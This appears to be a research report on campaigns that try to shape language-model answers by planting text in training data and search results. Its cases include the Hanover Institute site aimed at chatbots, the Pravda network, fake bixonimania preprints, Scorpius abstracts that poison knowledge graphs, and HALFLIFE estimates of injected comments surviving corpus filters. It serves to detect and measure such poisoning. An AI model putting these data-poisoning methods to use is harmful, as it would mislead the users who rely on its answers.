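The Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which began publishing in August 2026, is a more complicated case because it names its sponsor. A notice at the bottom of the site, quoted in Communicate Online's *Why is Havas Working On Unethical PR for the Israeli Government?*, names Piro, a New York media company, as distributor on behalf of Havas Media Germany, which acts for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency. The rest of the site looks like that of an American think tank. A NewsGuard analyst told Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, that the imitation was perfect down to the generic name and the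 red, white and blue colour scheme (*Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots*, 2026).

The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) reports that the usual checks turned up no legal entity with the think tank's name in any jurisdiction, no physical address, no named staff and no bylines. The terms of use refer to the laws of the state "in which the Institute is established" without naming the state. The site also published faster than real institutes do, with 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words between August 6 and 14, 73 of them on two days.

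Archived copies of a site are better evidence of when its pages went up than the dates printed on them. Two reports that Piro filed with the US Justice Department, Hanover Institute's *We Read the 36 Most-Watched Israel-Gaza Explainers* (2026) and Hanover Institute's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World’s Banks?* (2026), are dated June 26 and July 7. Both also say "updated August 6", the first day of the Guardian's count. The studies may have been finished earlier, but someone who relied on the June and July dates would think the institute had started publishing weeks before it did.

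Hanover's reports are hard to fault by checking one fact at a time. They cite the World Bank, UN agencies and Amnesty International, and some contradict the Israeli government. One calls foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents, though Prime Minister Netanyahu has promoted that explanation. The journalists mostly object to the framing, which becomes visible when one counts repeated arguments and sources across the whole collection. The Guardian found 20 reports that responded to accusations of genocide or apartheid by noting that no court had issued a verdict. One study of antisemitic Facebook comments appeared 454 times in 88 reports, including reports on land registration and the death toll in Gaza.

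A language model probably wrote much of the text. Gault (2026), in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, ran three articles through the AI-writing detector Pangram, which classified everything except the bibliographies as machine-written. Responsible Statecraft tested 12 with another detector, GPTZero, which flagged 11 with high confidence and one with moderate confidence. Detectors make mistakes, but the agreement between these two, together with the pace of publication, is fairly persuasive. Machine-written text isn't necessarily false, and many legitimate sites now publish it.

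The evidence of a machine audience is stronger for Hanover than for Pravda, because a broken homepage could be the result of neglect, while hiring a firm to get cited by chatbots is deliberate. Hanover's site had an llms.txt file, which describes a website's contents for AI systems. At first it was the standard file from Res, a company that promises to get its clients cited by ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. After The Guardian archived the file on August 13, someone replaced it with one written for Hanover. Almost every headline on the site is a question that a person might type into a chatbot. Piro itself sells a service called AI Story Optimization, with text "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility".

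### What the Hanover filings establish

Piro's work for Israel is on the public record because the US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who work for foreign governments to disclose it. The largest contract, a $900,000 work order for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot", appears in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June. Of that sum, $400,000 was for video production costs. The work order does not mention Hanover or AI.

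In the later filings, The Jerusalem Post found an additional $100,000 work order, dated July 20, for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative" on behalf of Israel's Foreign Ministry. That description sounds much more like Hanover. Two days later Hai Tran, the founder of Res, registered as Piro's subcontractor for a flat fee of $50,000. The filings do not state that Tran worked on Hanover, that either budget was only for Hanover, or that Israel paid the full amounts. Responsible Statecraft writes that Piro received $900,000, which treats the value of a contract as a payment. It is safe to conclude that Israel funded the arrangement under which Piro distributed the reports. We do not know how much of the $1 million went into the institute.

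Hanover also told readers that it files every report with the U.S. Department of Justice. By September 4, Piro's filings of informational material in the department's register had reached number 60, fewer than half the 124 reports. The gap could be harmless, since one filing may contain several reports. This is easy to check, but nobody seems to have done so.

The campaign around Hanover is larger and more explicit about AI. Havas also pays Clock Tower X, the firm of Brad Parscale, who once managed Donald Trump's campaign. Clock Tower X's contract commits it to producing websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* points out that Piro's filings contain no such language. Havas's American subsidiary ended its own registration for Israel in October 2025. The German company that now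 pays the American contractors has no duty to file because it is a foreign principal, so outsiders have to reconstruct the campaign from each contractor's filings.

Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg replied that Israel had hired the firm to publish accurate, sourced facts and counter misinformation. The Israeli foreign ministry has said that the state conducts no "influence operations" in the United States and is careful to follow American law. Hanover says on its site that it omits bylines because findings should stand on their sources and because the subject attracts harassment. It now describes itself as government-funded and avoids the words "independent, nonpartisan or neutral". An earlier version of its funding page said it had no external funding, which Hanover now says was true at the time.

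The harassment argument is reasonable for individual researchers, but it doesn't explain the missing address or legal entity. A notice at the foot of a page also does little for someone who reads only a chatbot's summary. In an early test, The Jerusalem Post asked chatbots whether the Israeli army was the world's most moral. Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover, while Claude and Gemini didn't cite it. ChatGPT later gave the Guardian links to four Hanover reports and warned about the controversy over Hanover's funding.

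Companies buy the same service. Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* calls it generative engine optimization, the counterpart of search engine optimization, and adds that Israel is far from its only user. Much of this work is firms improving their own websites, which deceives nobody. But Piro also offers to place material on "trusted third-party properties we build". A site built by the advertiser's agency is not a third party, so investigators looking into a product recommendation should check the recommending site as they would a political think tank.

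### Links from pages that people already trust

An operation can also get a trusted page to cite it instead of imitating one. An editor added two Pravda links to a French Wikipedia article. The United States sanctioned the Strategic Culture Foundation in 2021 for spreading false information with Russian intelligence agencies. According to Baker and Bengani, reports in 2022 found that Wikipedia pages in Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and other languages also referred to the foundation.

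A link of this kind affects a model less than the sentence it supports. Software that turns Wikipedia into plain text often drops the footnotes, so a model may be trained on the claim without any sign of its source. Removing Pravda's domains from a corpus would leave the Wikipedia sentence in place.

Real news outlets can also spread planted material without knowing it. In a leaked chat from January 2025 or earlier, a Kremlin official wrote of preliminary agreements with major Israeli media to publish expert commentary under the name of Paul Vallely, a retired American general. In March 2025 a regional Israeli radio station broadcast an interview in which Vallely predicted a change of power in Ukraine, and TASS quoted it. Checks of the station's registration, staff and address would have found nothing wrong. The leaked files do not show whether Vallely knew that a Russian campaign was involved.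 He told Laine and colleagues that he did not recall the interview and had no formal relationship with any Russian entity.

The website checks don't catch a borrowed citation, because the page that carries it is genuine, so the investigator has to trace the claim to whoever reported it first. This is fairly easy on Wikipedia, where a link search lists the articles that point to a given domain. The edit history shows when each link was added and by which account, and that account's other edits are also public. Newspapers and radio stations keep no such public record, so the investigator usually has to ask the editor where the material came from.

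## Recognising fake journals and forged papers

A forged paper can be more useful to a propagandist than a forged news story, because developers often seek out scientific papers, and many training corpora include a separate collection of them. The quality filters that developers run on ordinary web pages also tend to favour academic prose, even when it describes invented patients.

Scholarly search engines do little to screen papers either. Google Scholar finds papers with automated crawlers and selects them mainly on technical criteria, as Haider and colleagues (2024) explain in *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*. Anyone can upload a paper for it to index. It also indexes preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, the assessment by other specialists that precedes publication. Users cannot limit a search to peer-reviewed work.

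### Forgery for money

Most fake scholarship is produced for money. A *hijacked journal* is a copy of a real one. The hijacker sets up a website using the real journal's title and ISSN (the number that identifies a periodical) and charges authors to publish there. The method resembles the cloning of newspapers, but it mainly deceives the authors who pay. Some copies get into the databases that universities use to judge journals. Anna Abalkina, in *Challenges posed by hijacked journals in Scopus* (2024), found at least 67 hijacked journals that had got into Scopus, one of the largest of these databases.

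A *predatory journal* has its own name and collects the same kind of fee, but reviews papers badly or not at all. A *paper mill* sells finished articles, or places on their author lists, to researchers who need publications, and these articles can end up in respectable journals. In a *machine-fabricated paper*, a language model has written much of the text and the authors don't disclose it. A *fabricated preprint* is an invented study posted on a preprint server, which doesn't require a journal.

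Haider and colleagues searched Google Scholar for two phrases that ChatGPT often produced at the time, "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data". They read the 227 papers they found and judged that 139 had used a chatbot deceptively or without declaring it. Of these, 89 were in journals outside the main quality-controlled databases, 19 were in journals inside them, 19 were student papers and 12 were working papers. More than half dealt with computing, the environment or health.

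These numbers don't show how common such papers are. The search could find only papers that still contained the chatbot's stock phrases, and the researchers did not compare the 139 with the total number of papers on Google Scholar. They warn of "evidence hacking", the coordinated manipulation of the research that governments and the public rely on, but they attribute none of the 139 papers to such a campaign. Pressure to publish is a more likely explanation for most of them.

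The study's count of copies is more useful to a corpus builder. The 47 papers on health and the environment appeared at 102 web addresses, including pages on ResearchGate, a social network for academics. A publisher that retracts one of these papers can mark its own copy, but a crawler may already have collected another copy elsewhere.

Peer review doesn't always catch an invented disease. In 2025 the journal *Medicine* published a case report about a healthy man whose heart was in his abdomen. The images apparently came from a 2015 April Fools' article about "Tin Man Syndrome". After critics pointed this out, the journal retracted the report and five other papers that shared authors with it. According to Retraction Watch (2025), which tracks withdrawn research, the retraction notice states that the authors could not provide the necessary documentation. The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper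 Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* adds that none of the six papers had been cited. There is no sign that anyone wrote the report to influence a language model, but it could still have entered a training corpus as peer-reviewed medicine.

### Forgery to plant a claim

Cases of forging a paper to plant a claim are much rarer, and the two best-known ones are experiments. In the first, *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), Yang and colleagues studied medical knowledge graphs, which are databases of links between drugs, diseases and genes that software extracts from published papers. They built Scorpius, a program that writes a fake abstract connecting a chosen drug to a chosen disease. For 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs they tested, adding a single fake abstract to the material for a graph built from about 3.8 million papers moved the drug from the top 1,000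 candidates for the disease into the top ten.

That result doesn't carry over to language-model training. A knowledge graph records each link the software extracts, so one paper can create a link that no other paper supports. In pretraining, one document changes the weights only slightly. Scorpius is a better guide to retrieval, where a chatbot may also base its answer on a single paper. The team itself added the abstracts, so the experiment does not test how easily a forger could get one published.

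The second experiment took place on the open web. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania and attributed it to blue light from screens. She told Scientific American (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*) that she wanted to show her students how information gets into language models. Her team published two blog posts on Medium and two preprints under false names.

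The preprints were full of jokes. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding. It also contains errors that a specialist would notice without getting the jokes. The preprint gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, and sorts patients into skin types Q and Z on a scale whose six types are numbered I to VI.

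The experiment's main events, and the evidence for each, are as follows.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-March 2024 | First blog post appears on Medium | Later accounts; the post is offline |
| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot calls bixonimania a rare condition | Press account |
| 26 April 2024 | First preprint goes online | Preprint server's record |
| 6 May 2024 | Second preprint goes online | Preprint server's record |
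| 27 November 2024 | A paper in the journal *Cureus* cites the disease as real | The paper itself |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts that paper | Retraction notice |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment | Published article |
| 10 April 2026 | The server withdraws the second preprint | Withdrawal notice |

### What the chatbots' answers show

The preprint server received the first of the two fake papers, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), on 15 April and published it eleven days later, according to its record. If Copilot was already describing the disease on 13 April, neither preprint can have been its source. These dates don't fit well with the usual summary of the experiment, which is that fake papers fooled the chatbots. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*, for example, says chatbots were describing the disease within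 weeks of the two studies going online.

The date comes from *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima, and needs some caution because the article wrongly says the preprints appeared on a fictional academic network. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes the same answer from *Nature* but dates it only to April 2024. If the exact day is right, Copilot either found the blog posts or made up a description to suit the name in the question. Chatbots sometimes explain things that don't exist, so an answer to "what is bixonimania?" cannot by itself show that the chatbot had read about it.

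Answers to questions that don't name the disease are much better evidence. According to Smithsonian magazine, some of the quoted answers came from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. A chatbot is very unlikely to produce the word "bixonimania" by chance, so if it uses the word when the question didn't, it must have got it from somewhere.

The effect could also be weak. Osmanovic Thunström said that when she described the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned the time she spent looking at screens. A patient with sore eyes would probably have had to steer the conversation for some time to get the false diagnosis.

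Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* reports that a chatbot said bixonimania affected one in 90,000 people. The first preprint's abstract gives that figure, but the first blog post may well have given it too, since it was titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?". Without a copy of the post, we can tell that the chatbot drew on planted text but not which piece of it.

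Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School, whom Qazinform cites, says models are more likely to elaborate on false information that looks like formal medical writing. The bixonimania experiment cannot test this because the team described the invented disease in both blogs and preprints, and a chatbot that repeated the claim could have used either. A test would need one invented disease that appeared only in blogs and another only in papers.

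### Training or search

Search explains the first answers much better than Common Crawl and training data, which Osmanovic Thunström mainly cited when explaining the experiment to Scientific American. Copilot runs on Microsoft's Bing search engine, and the answer of 13 April came only about four weeks after the first blog post, a much shorter gap than in the Jepp Hansen case. Bixonimania was also a perfect data void, since nobody else had ever used the word.

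The later answers are harder to explain. By 2025 a developer could have trained a model on the blog posts, the preprints and the *Cureus* paper, but a chatbot with search could also have found them online. Osmanovic Thunström said she noticed that the blogs and preprints had been "picked up", apparently judging by the chatbots' answers. Those answers don't show whether a developer trained on a page or a search engine found it. Looking up the pages in Common Crawl's public index would at least show whether its crawler had copied them.

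In *Nature*'s own 2026 test, according to Straight Arrow News, Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, called bixonimania an emerging disease, while ChatGPT said that it was probably made up or a fringe idea. Several chatbots corrected their answers after *Nature* published its article, perhaps only because they found the new coverage, as may also have happened after Thomas Germain's hot-dog hoax. According to Qazinform, Google told reporters that the earlier answers came from older models, and OpenAI said that its current models give safer health information. Neither statement, as reported, settles whether the older models had learned about the disease in training.

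### From a preprint into a journal

The citation in *Cureus* is the best-documented step. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (2024), Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra studied 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM) at a hospital in northern India. In one sentence of their discussion, they called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". They did not claim to have seen a case. Some press accounts mention several researchers citing the preprints, but they identify only the *Cureus* paper.

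Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made language models treat the disease as more credible. That is plausible, but chatbots were already repeating the claim seven months before the paper appeared, and she does not compare their answers before and after it.

The correction took 16 months. The journal's *Retraction* notice (2026) cites three irrelevant references, one of them to "a fictitious disease", as the reason, and records that the authors disagree with the decision. The notice is a separate document with its own identifier, so a corpus can contain the paper without it. Because the notice never uses the word "bixonimania", even a model trained on both documents would be unlikely to connect the notice with that name.

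The preprint server took almost two years to withdraw the second preprint. Its withdrawal notice for *Bixonimania* replaces the text with a statement that the content was fabricated, but does not affect copies that crawlers had already made.

### Checking a paper

A DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for a paper, is a sensible place to start, but a working DOI shows only that somebody registered the document. The first bixonimania preprint had one, and it led to a real server with a real publisher, MDPI, behind it. DOIs are more useful for detecting hijacked journals. The link should lead to the publisher's own site, and the article should appear there in the cited issue. An investigator who has only the suspect site's address can look up the journal's ISSN in the international register and compare the publisher listed there with the one on the site. Contact details should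 come from the register or an old printed issue, since a hijacker controls everything on the copied site.

Checking the authors would have exposed the preprints within minutes. Izgubljenovic's employer, Asteria Horizon University of Nova City, California, does not exist, and the second preprint misspells the university's name. The same preprint credits an N. Skanesson with part of the research but leaves that person off the author list. But this check would not catch a real doctor who cites a false paper, as the *Cureus* case shows. It is also weak against paper mills, because their customers are usually real people with real jobs.

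Retraction databases, such as the one that Retraction Watch runs, let corpus builders screen a whole collection at once. Matching by DOI misses copies on other sites that have no DOI, so it makes sense to match titles and authors as well. The main weakness is that retractions can come late. A corpus built in 2025 and checked against every retraction published by then would have kept both the preprints and the *Cureus* paper. Builders therefore need to repeat the check for each new version of a corpus, and a paper's absence from the database is no evidence that it is sound.

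The reference list is also worth checking. Three of the nine references in the second preprint have "bixonimania" in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, the year before the team first used the word in public. They look like evidence of an established field to a language model or a hurried reader, but an investigator who searched the named journals would not find them.

The most reliable check is whether anyone else has found the same thing with their own data. Counting publications is not enough. Someone searching for bixonimania in early 2025 could have listed six works: two preprints, a peer-reviewed article and three earlier studies. But the three earlier studies did not exist, both preprints came from one team, and the article relied on a citation. The article did include new data from 250 patients, with a statistical association between screen time and darker circles, but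 this concerns an ordinary complaint and is not evidence of a new disease. An investigator who traced each work back to its patients or measurements would have found no evidence for bixonimania.

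## Counting propaganda in web crawls and training corpora

Once investigators have a list of a campaign's sites or articles, they can count them in a web crawl and then in the corpora that developers build from it. Common Crawl publishes an index that makes the first count fairly easy. *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* describes it as a table with one row per crawled page, giving the host, the language, whether the download succeeded and where to find the saved text. Anyone can search the index with ordinary database queries without downloading the crawl.

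The second count needs a corpus that outsiders can inspect. FineWeb and some other open corpora keep each page's web address, so investigators can search them with the same list of domains. The makers of most commercial models don't publish their training data, so for those models investigators can only count pages in open corpora built from the same crawls. The last step is to convert the counts into shares, by language and by topic.

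### Matching by address and by text

Searching by address requires a list that includes the domains Pravda no longer uses but isn't too broad. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024, excluding English, for 306 domains that he associated with the Pravda network. He found almost 2 million documents for 2024, but also 880,000 for 2020, three years before the first site under the Pravda name. A third of all the matches were in Slovak and another third in Ukrainian. *Pravda* is also the name of a long-established Slovak daily, and Ukrainska Pravda is a well-known independent news site in Kyiv, so the list probably included some ordinary newspapers. Brandizzi classed only about 2.68% of the matching texts as hardcore propaganda. Opening a few pages from each domain before including it would help anyone repeating his count avoid such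 mismatches.

Even a perfect list of domains misses reposts on other people's sites. To find those, an investigator has to compare the texts. One common method takes every run of five consecutive words in each document and scores how similar two documents' sets of runs are. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this method to search CulturaX, a multilingual corpus, for articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. Only 12% of the documents they matched were on a known government or news domain, so searching for those domains alone would have missed about 88%.

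To find translations and rewritten articles, software can instead compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Some embeddings work across languages. Comparing embeddings will also match a false story with an honest report on the same event, or with an article debunking it, so someone has to read the matches. Searching for the unusual names in a planted story usually finds translations too, and it may be the only one of these methods that finds a laundered copy, such as a single sentence that a journalist or Wikipedia editor has restated in their own words.

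Pravda's articles are all copies, so text matching measures how much of the material is in a corpus, regardless of which site it came from. Matching web addresses shows how much of it came from Pravda's own pages. An investigator needs both numbers to work out what Pravda added.

### Pravda's pages in Common Crawl

DFRLab did the main public count of Pravda pages in a crawl. It drew on CheckFirst's database of Pravda articles and queried the Common Crawl index. The whole archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

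DFRLab attributes this partly to the site's robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which parts of the site they may visit, and its sitemap, which search engines also use and which makes up for the broken homepage. Neither file explains why the number rose sharply in November 2024, unless the operators added the sitemap at about that time. DFRLab suggests that Common Crawl's software had begun to rate the domain as more valuable. The site's changes of domain may also have contributed, because DFRLab's figures cover only news-pravda.com and leave out pages saved under an earlier domain.

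The crawler still collects only a small part of what Pravda publishes. DFRLab found that the sitemap was gaining pages much faster than the archive was. At the pace the American Sunlight Project measured in January 2025, the American edition alone would publish 40,000 articles in about 23 days.

### What 40,000 pages amount to

If a single Common Crawl release contained all 40,000 pages, they would be 0.002% of its roughly 2 billion pages, or one page in 50,000. DFRLab's wording suggests that 40,000 is a running total across releases, because it gives the earlier figure of 37 as the count for the entire archive. Twelve monthly releases hold about 24 billion saved pages, and 40,000 is less than 0.0002% of that.

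It also isn't clear whether DFRLab counted articles or saved copies of articles. Crawlers revisit pages. Common Crawl's *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports that only 636 million of that month's 2.29 billion pages were at addresses no earlier crawl had visited. If DFRLab counted rows in the index, some of the 40,000 are the same article saved again. A careful count would give the numbers of distinct addresses and copies in each release, since a developer may use one release or many.

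The share is tiny by any of these calculations. It makes more sense to compare planted pages with other pages on the same subject and in the same language, because most of the web is about unrelated subjects, and a recipe or a hotel review does little to change what a model writes about Ukraine.

The share of planted text depends heavily on which pages it is compared with. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that FineWeb kept 197 million English pages from a crawl in mid-2025. If all 40,000 Pravda pages had been in that crawl and had passed the filters, which is very unlikely, they would have made up 0.02% of the English pages. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify random samples from several open corpora, and found that between 4.5% and 6%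 of the pretraining documents leaned clearly to the political left or right. If 5% of FineWeb's English pages did, there would be about 10 million of them, and 40,000 Pravda pages would equal 0.4% of that number. Including neutral political reporting in the comparison would lower that figure. Among pages about a single invented story, such as the death of Jepp Hansen, the share of planted pages could have been close to 100% until journalists began to debunk it.

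Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX to state-coordinated texts, but up to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions.

Random sampling, as Ceron and colleagues used it, works well for estimating how much of a corpus deals with a subject, but poorly for finding planted pages. Their largest sample had about 474,000 documents. If planted pages made up 0.002% of a corpus, a sample of that size would contain about nine of them.

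DFRLab says that so much Russian propaganda "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. Its count doesn't justify that much confidence, because it doesn't give Pravda's share of the pages on any one subject and can't show how many of the 40,000 would pass a developer's filters.

### Testing whether a model has memorised the text

DFRLab also looked for signs that a model had been trained on propaganda. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the first sentence of a known article and checked whether the model wrote the rest. The test works better on a base model, which simply continues text, than on a chatbot. Most of Pravda's output is too recent to be in this model's training data, so DFRLab used older material from other sources.

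The clearest result came from a January 2023 RT article that promoted the Kremlin's false story about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl saved the article at least 17 times during 2023, and Llama completed it almost word for word. A model is unlikely to guess a long passage that precisely, so the text was very probably in its training data. However, it may have come from other websites that republish RT's articles rather than from those 17 copies. RT is also a state broadcaster that publishes under its own name, so the result isn't evidence that a covert network got anything into the model.

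DFRLab ran the same test on Doppelgänger, the campaign that clones European newspapers. Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages from one of the campaign's sites, Reliable Russian News, during 2023, but DFRLab couldn't get Llama to reproduce any of the site's text. DFRLab concluded that a page's presence in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee that a model will be trained on it. That is true, but this test is weak evidence for it, because models mostly recite passages they have seen many times. A model might be able to recite one page that appeared 17 times in its training data but nothing from ten thousand different pages that each appeared once. Meta's filters may have removed the Doppelgänger pages, or Llama may have been trained on them, and even picked up some of their claims, without memorising the wording.

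The third case was Glassbridge, Google's name for a network of Chinese public relations firms whose websites carry Chinese state media under other names. Common Crawl had indexed many of these sites, but its crawler doesn't run JavaScript, the browser code that loads their articles. DFRLab opened several of the saved pages and found no article text. Llama didn't reproduce any of the articles either. Counting index rows without opening the pages would have shown a large Chinese operation in the crawl, even though it contained no articles for a model to learn from.

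Glassbridge's sites also carry paid press releases, which load without JavaScript and which the crawler saved properly. Llama reproduced one almost word for word, in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN announced *The Legacy of War*, a documentary for the twentieth anniversary of the Iraq War. Llama also reproduced phone numbers and web addresses from companies' announcements. DFRLab treats this as evidence that Glassbridge content had reached the model. But companies pay for press releases to appear on as many sites as possible, and DFRLab's picture of the CGTN announcement comes from PR Newswire, a large commercial distributor. Llama could have learned the text from any of the copies. To connect it to Glassbridge, DFRLab would have needed a passage that appeared only on Glassbridge's sites.

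DFRLab's results show that Llama memorised some state-sponsored text, but they can't be turned into a rate because DFRLab doesn't report how many passages it tried from each source. A stronger test would use a fixed number of articles from each source and ordinary news articles that Common Crawl had saved equally often. It would also include articles published after the model's training data ends, to measure how often the model produces a close match by guessing.

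### State media that publish openly

Covert networks hide who runs them, so investigators have to establish which sites belong to a campaign before they can count its text. State broadcasters and news agencies are much easier to list because they publish under their own names, and they also publish far more text. Their presence in a corpus doesn't show that anyone tried to influence a language model, since most of them were writing for people long before chatbots existed.

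Li and colleagues made the largest count of such outlets. They started with State Media Monitor, a database that grades state and public media by funding, ownership and editorial control. It covers editorially independent broadcasters like the BBC as well as outlets like RT. The database doesn't always give an outlet's website, so the researchers had a language model propose an address for each one and then checked the addresses by hand. This gave them 1,183 addresses. They extracted every page with a matching domain from FineWeb, which covers English, and FineWeb-2, which covers other languages. The dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

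More than half of the 118 million articles are repeats. FineWeb's builders removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because models trained on data deduplicated across all the crawls did worse. An article that stayed online for years can therefore appear dozens of times. Li and colleagues had 58 million articles left when they kept only the latest copy from each address, and the number in English fell from 79 million to 21 million. They argue that 118 million is the right figure for training, because a model trained on the whole corpus would be trained on the repeats too. Repetition also makes memorisation more likely, as the RT article suggests.

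FineWeb contains 8.26 million English pages from Russian state outlets, including repeats. That is about 200 times the number of English Pravda pages DFRLab found in the unfiltered archive. Pravda takes much of its material from those outlets.

State media of all kinds make up between 0.2% and 0.6% of the English pages in each FineWeb crawl. The share of those state media pages that came from outlets under editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Most of the recent rise is due to the loss of pages from independent state outlets. Based on the published percentages, controlled outlets had about 300,000 pages in the first crawl and 350,000 in the last, while independent ones fell from about 470,000 to 20,000. Li and colleagues attribute the steep fall since 2024 to publishers telling AI crawlers to stay away. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) warns that uneven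 blocking by news sites may skew training data towards low-quality or polarised content. The loss of good reporting also helps covert campaigns, because the same number of planted pages then makes up a larger share of the crawl.

The trend also depends on how the outlets are labelled. The researchers applied the 2025 grades to every year, although State Media Monitor moved the U.S. Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled only in 2025. With the 2022 grades, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%, so the change is still large.

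### Shares by language

Outside English, the share varies enormously.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Share from state media | Part of that share from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 95 million | 3.4% | 91.4% |
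| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

A high share of state media pages isn't necessarily a sign of propaganda. In Norwegian Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, all of these pages come from independent public broadcasting. The 17.8% figure for Uyghur should not be read as the share of Chinese government propaganda in Uyghur text either. The remaining 41.5% of the Uyghur state media pages come from ungraded outlets, and the controlled outlets may include Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster that had a Uyghur service and reported critically on China.

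The table shows how little text it would take to account for a large share of a small language's training data. The 40,000 pages that are a tiny share of the English pages would equal almost a quarter of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2.

The 0.2% figure for Chinese probably far understates the share of state-written text, because it counts only pages on the outlets' own domains. Waight and colleagues compared texts instead and found about eight times as much. That ratio is only a rough guide, because the two studies used different corpora and looked for different outlets. Still, about an eighth of the matches in the text comparison were on known government or news domains, which is close to what the ratio implies. The other shares in the table may also be too low, by amounts nobody has measured.

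Li and colleagues compared Russian and Ukrainian state-controlled outlets on particular subjects, but did not calculate state media's share of news pages alone, which they consider a better measure than its share of all pages. Their English set had 215,984 Russian articles and 4,066 Ukrainian ones. They used a language model to extract individual factual statements from the articles, and grouped the statements by topic. On most of the ten topics about Crimea, Russian outlets supplied between 95% and 99% of the English statements. The two sides were much closer in the countries' own languages, where Russian outlets supplied 64.6% of the statements about the 2014 referendum. These figures exclude private and independent media, so they don't measure Russia's share of all the text about Crimea in a model's training data. They do show that one government can supply nearly all the state media content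 on a subject in one language and a much smaller share in another.

### What happens when a model retrieves state media

Li and colleagues also tested how retrieved state media articles affect a model's answers. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in English and in the claimants' languages. The models answered without retrieval, with Wikipedia articles, and with articles from the claimants' state media. In some of the state media runs, the models received only articles from Russian outlets when the question was in Russian. In others, they received articles from all the claimants' outlets together.

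The researchers measured accuracy by whether the answer in English agreed with Wikipedia. Retrieving state media lowered agreement in 8 of 16 combinations of model and setting, left it unchanged in 6 and raised it in 2. Retrieving Wikipedia raised agreement in 7 of 8, as expected, since Wikipedia was also the standard for accuracy.

When each question retrieved only English-language articles from the country whose language it was asked in, the answers began to depend heavily on the question's language. Llama's and Command-R's answers matched Wikipedia more than twice as often in the language of the country that controls the territory as in the other claimants' languages. Articles in the country's own language had a weaker effect. Outlets may write more one-sidedly for foreigners, or the models may give more weight to English text, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Mixing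 articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent between languages, but those answers matched Wikipedia least often.

This test was deliberately unfavourable because the models could retrieve only state media. An ordinary search for Crimea also returns encyclopedias, news agencies and independent newspapers. The results are more relevant to languages like Uyghur or Belarusian, where there may be few other pages to find. The models were released in 2024, and Li and colleagues leave to later work whether newer ones respond the same way.

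## Estimating what survives text extraction and filtering

DFRLab's count couldn't show how many of the 40,000 Pravda pages would pass a developer's filters. Graf and colleagues devised a method, HALFLIFE, to estimate such numbers. They applied it to comments left under other people's articles, but much of the reasoning also applies to a campaign's own sites.

### The public-comment estimate

HALFLIFE treats inclusion probability as a product of three probabilities:

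P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(text is captured) × P(page is not filtered out)

Each probability applies only to pages that passed the previous step. For example, the probability of passing the filters applies only to pages where the extraction software captured the planted text.

Graf and colleagues worked on saved copies of web pages rather than posting on live sites, to avoid harming anyone. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced the real comments with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the altered pages through the extraction software and filters of Dolma 3. They also posted comments on a private WordPress installation to confirm that the text appears in the page a crawler saves.

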